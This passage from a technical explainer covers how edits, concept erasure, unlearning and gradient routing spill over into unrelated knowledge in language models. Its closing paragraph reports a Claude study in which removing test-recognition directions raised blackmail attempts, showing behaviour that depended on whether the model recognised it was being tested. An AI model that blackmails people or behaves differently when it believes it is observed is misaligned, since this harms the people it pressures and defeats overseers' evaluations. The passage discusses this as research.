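Small overlaps add up over many edits. Suppose a block has 16,384 neurons, the keys are random unit vectors, and the edits are independent and equally large. After T edits, the unwanted change for an unrelated key is about $\sqrt{T/16{,}384}$ times the size of one edit. That is 8% after 100 edits, 35% after 2,000 and 78% after 10,000. Crowding alone would therefore eventually cause serious damage, unlike in the steering example, where only one vector is added and the effect is very small.

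*Knowledge in Superposition* treats lossless editing as equivalent to the absence of superposition. That is too strong, because keys can overlap even when the model has spare capacity. The keys for two facts about the same person, for example, may be mostly the same. Some spillover is desirable. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy.

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to protect existing knowledge by projection. As *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes it, the method finds the directions $U_{\text{top}}$ that existing keys use most and removes them from the update:

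$$\Delta W' = \Delta W\,P,\qquad P = I-U_{\text{top}}U_{\text{top}}^{\mathsf T}.$$

A key that lies entirely in the protected directions then produces the same output as before. But the edit is weaker whenever the new key lies partly in those directions. With the simple update above, a key with a quarter of its squared length outside the protected directions gets a quarter of the intended change. Making the update four times as large restores the full change but also multiplies any leakage by four.

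Leakage occurs because existing keys have some energy in nearly every direction, so the projection can protect them only approximately. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured leakage over 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection.

Other results are less alarming. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) extended the original tests from 3,000 edits to 10,000. Performance declined at around 5,000 edits, but the models did not collapse, and GPT-J, an older model, recovered almost completely. The study suggests that performance may decline because the edits run out of unprotected directions, though that would not explain GPT-J's recovery.

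Overlap may not be the main problem. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) blame two other causes: editing methods overfit to the new facts, and repeated edits make the edited matrix much larger, which gives its output too much weight in the stream. They made 10,000 edits without loss of performance on other tasks by stopping each edit earlier and limiting the matrix's growth. This does not rule out interference, since smaller updates also leak less through the same overlaps, but it shows that a model can hold 10,000 edits without giving every fact its own direction.

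### Erasing concepts and unlearning

Concept erasure removes a direction from the residual stream so that later components can no longer read the concept. If that direction is estimated as a difference in means, as in the simplest probe, errors in the estimate can cause more spillover than crowding does.

Suppose the model stores two features along perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, and we want to erase the first. If the examples used to estimate its direction differ equally in both features, the estimate is $u=(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$. When only the first feature is active, deleting $u$ turns the stream from $w_1$ into $(w_1-w_2)/2$. Half of the first feature's signal remains, and the second feature now has a reading of −½. Examples that differ only in the first feature would fix this. Extra dimensions would not help, because the two features are already perpendicular.

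Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or abilities, such as expertise that would help someone build a biological weapon. RMU, a common method, trains the model to move its stream vectors on hazardous text towards a random direction, while a second objective keeps them unchanged on ordinary text. When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, the edited model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material, but kept most of its knowledge of general biology and computer science. Shared meaning explains this pattern better than random overlap, which would affect unrelated subjects just as much.

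### Giving features room of their own

Developers could try to prevent spillover by reserving dimensions of the stream for safety-relevant features. In principle, this would have little effect on the rest of the model. Reserving 100 of 4,096 dimensions leaves 3,996 for everything else. With 40 other features active, the interference in a matched read rises from 0.099 to 0.100 of the signal, the same increase that one more active feature would cause. If narrowing the stream raises loss as much as widening it lowered loss in ByteDance's experiments, the model's loss would rise by about 0.001.

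Training is unlikely to reserve a dimension for a safety-relevant feature by itself. Under the rule for oversized users, a feature among a million in 4,096 dimensions needs about 244 times the average power or importance to get its own dimension. A rarely active feature for deception probably has far less. Developers would have to identify the feature during training and stop thousands of components from using its dimension for anything else.

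Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, reserves parameters instead of dimensions. Developers label the training examples that contain a certain kind of knowledge and let those examples update only a chosen set of neurons and attention heads. They can delete those components after training. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues tested a variant called selective gradient masking, which zeroes the labelled examples' updates to all other parameters. Restoring the removed biology knowledge to a small model took seven times as many steps of further training after this method as after RMU.

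Deleting a direction removes a little of every feature that overlaps with it, so deleting a component has fewer side effects. Removing a neuron removes only what that neuron writes, even if its write direction overlaps with thousands of features, and it slightly reduces interference with the remaining features. However, developers have to decide what to isolate before training and label the data for it, and the reserved parameters can't store other knowledge. Reserving parameters may limit the network more than reserving dimensions, because the theoretical results on computation suggest that networks run out of parameters before they run out of directions.

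Weight-sparse transformers take separation furthest. Training forces most of their weights to be zero, so each component reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the stream. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that this makes the parts responsible for a simple behaviour much smaller and easier to isolate. But their sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. That is a far larger drawback than losing 2.4% of the stream's dimensions, although it provides separation throughout the model and not only for a few chosen features.

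None of these methods can prevent spillover that follows from how the model uses a feature. In the Claude study, for example, removing the directions for words such as "fake" also increased blackmail attempts. Giving those words their own dimensions would not have prevented this, because the model's behaviour depended on whether it recognised the test.
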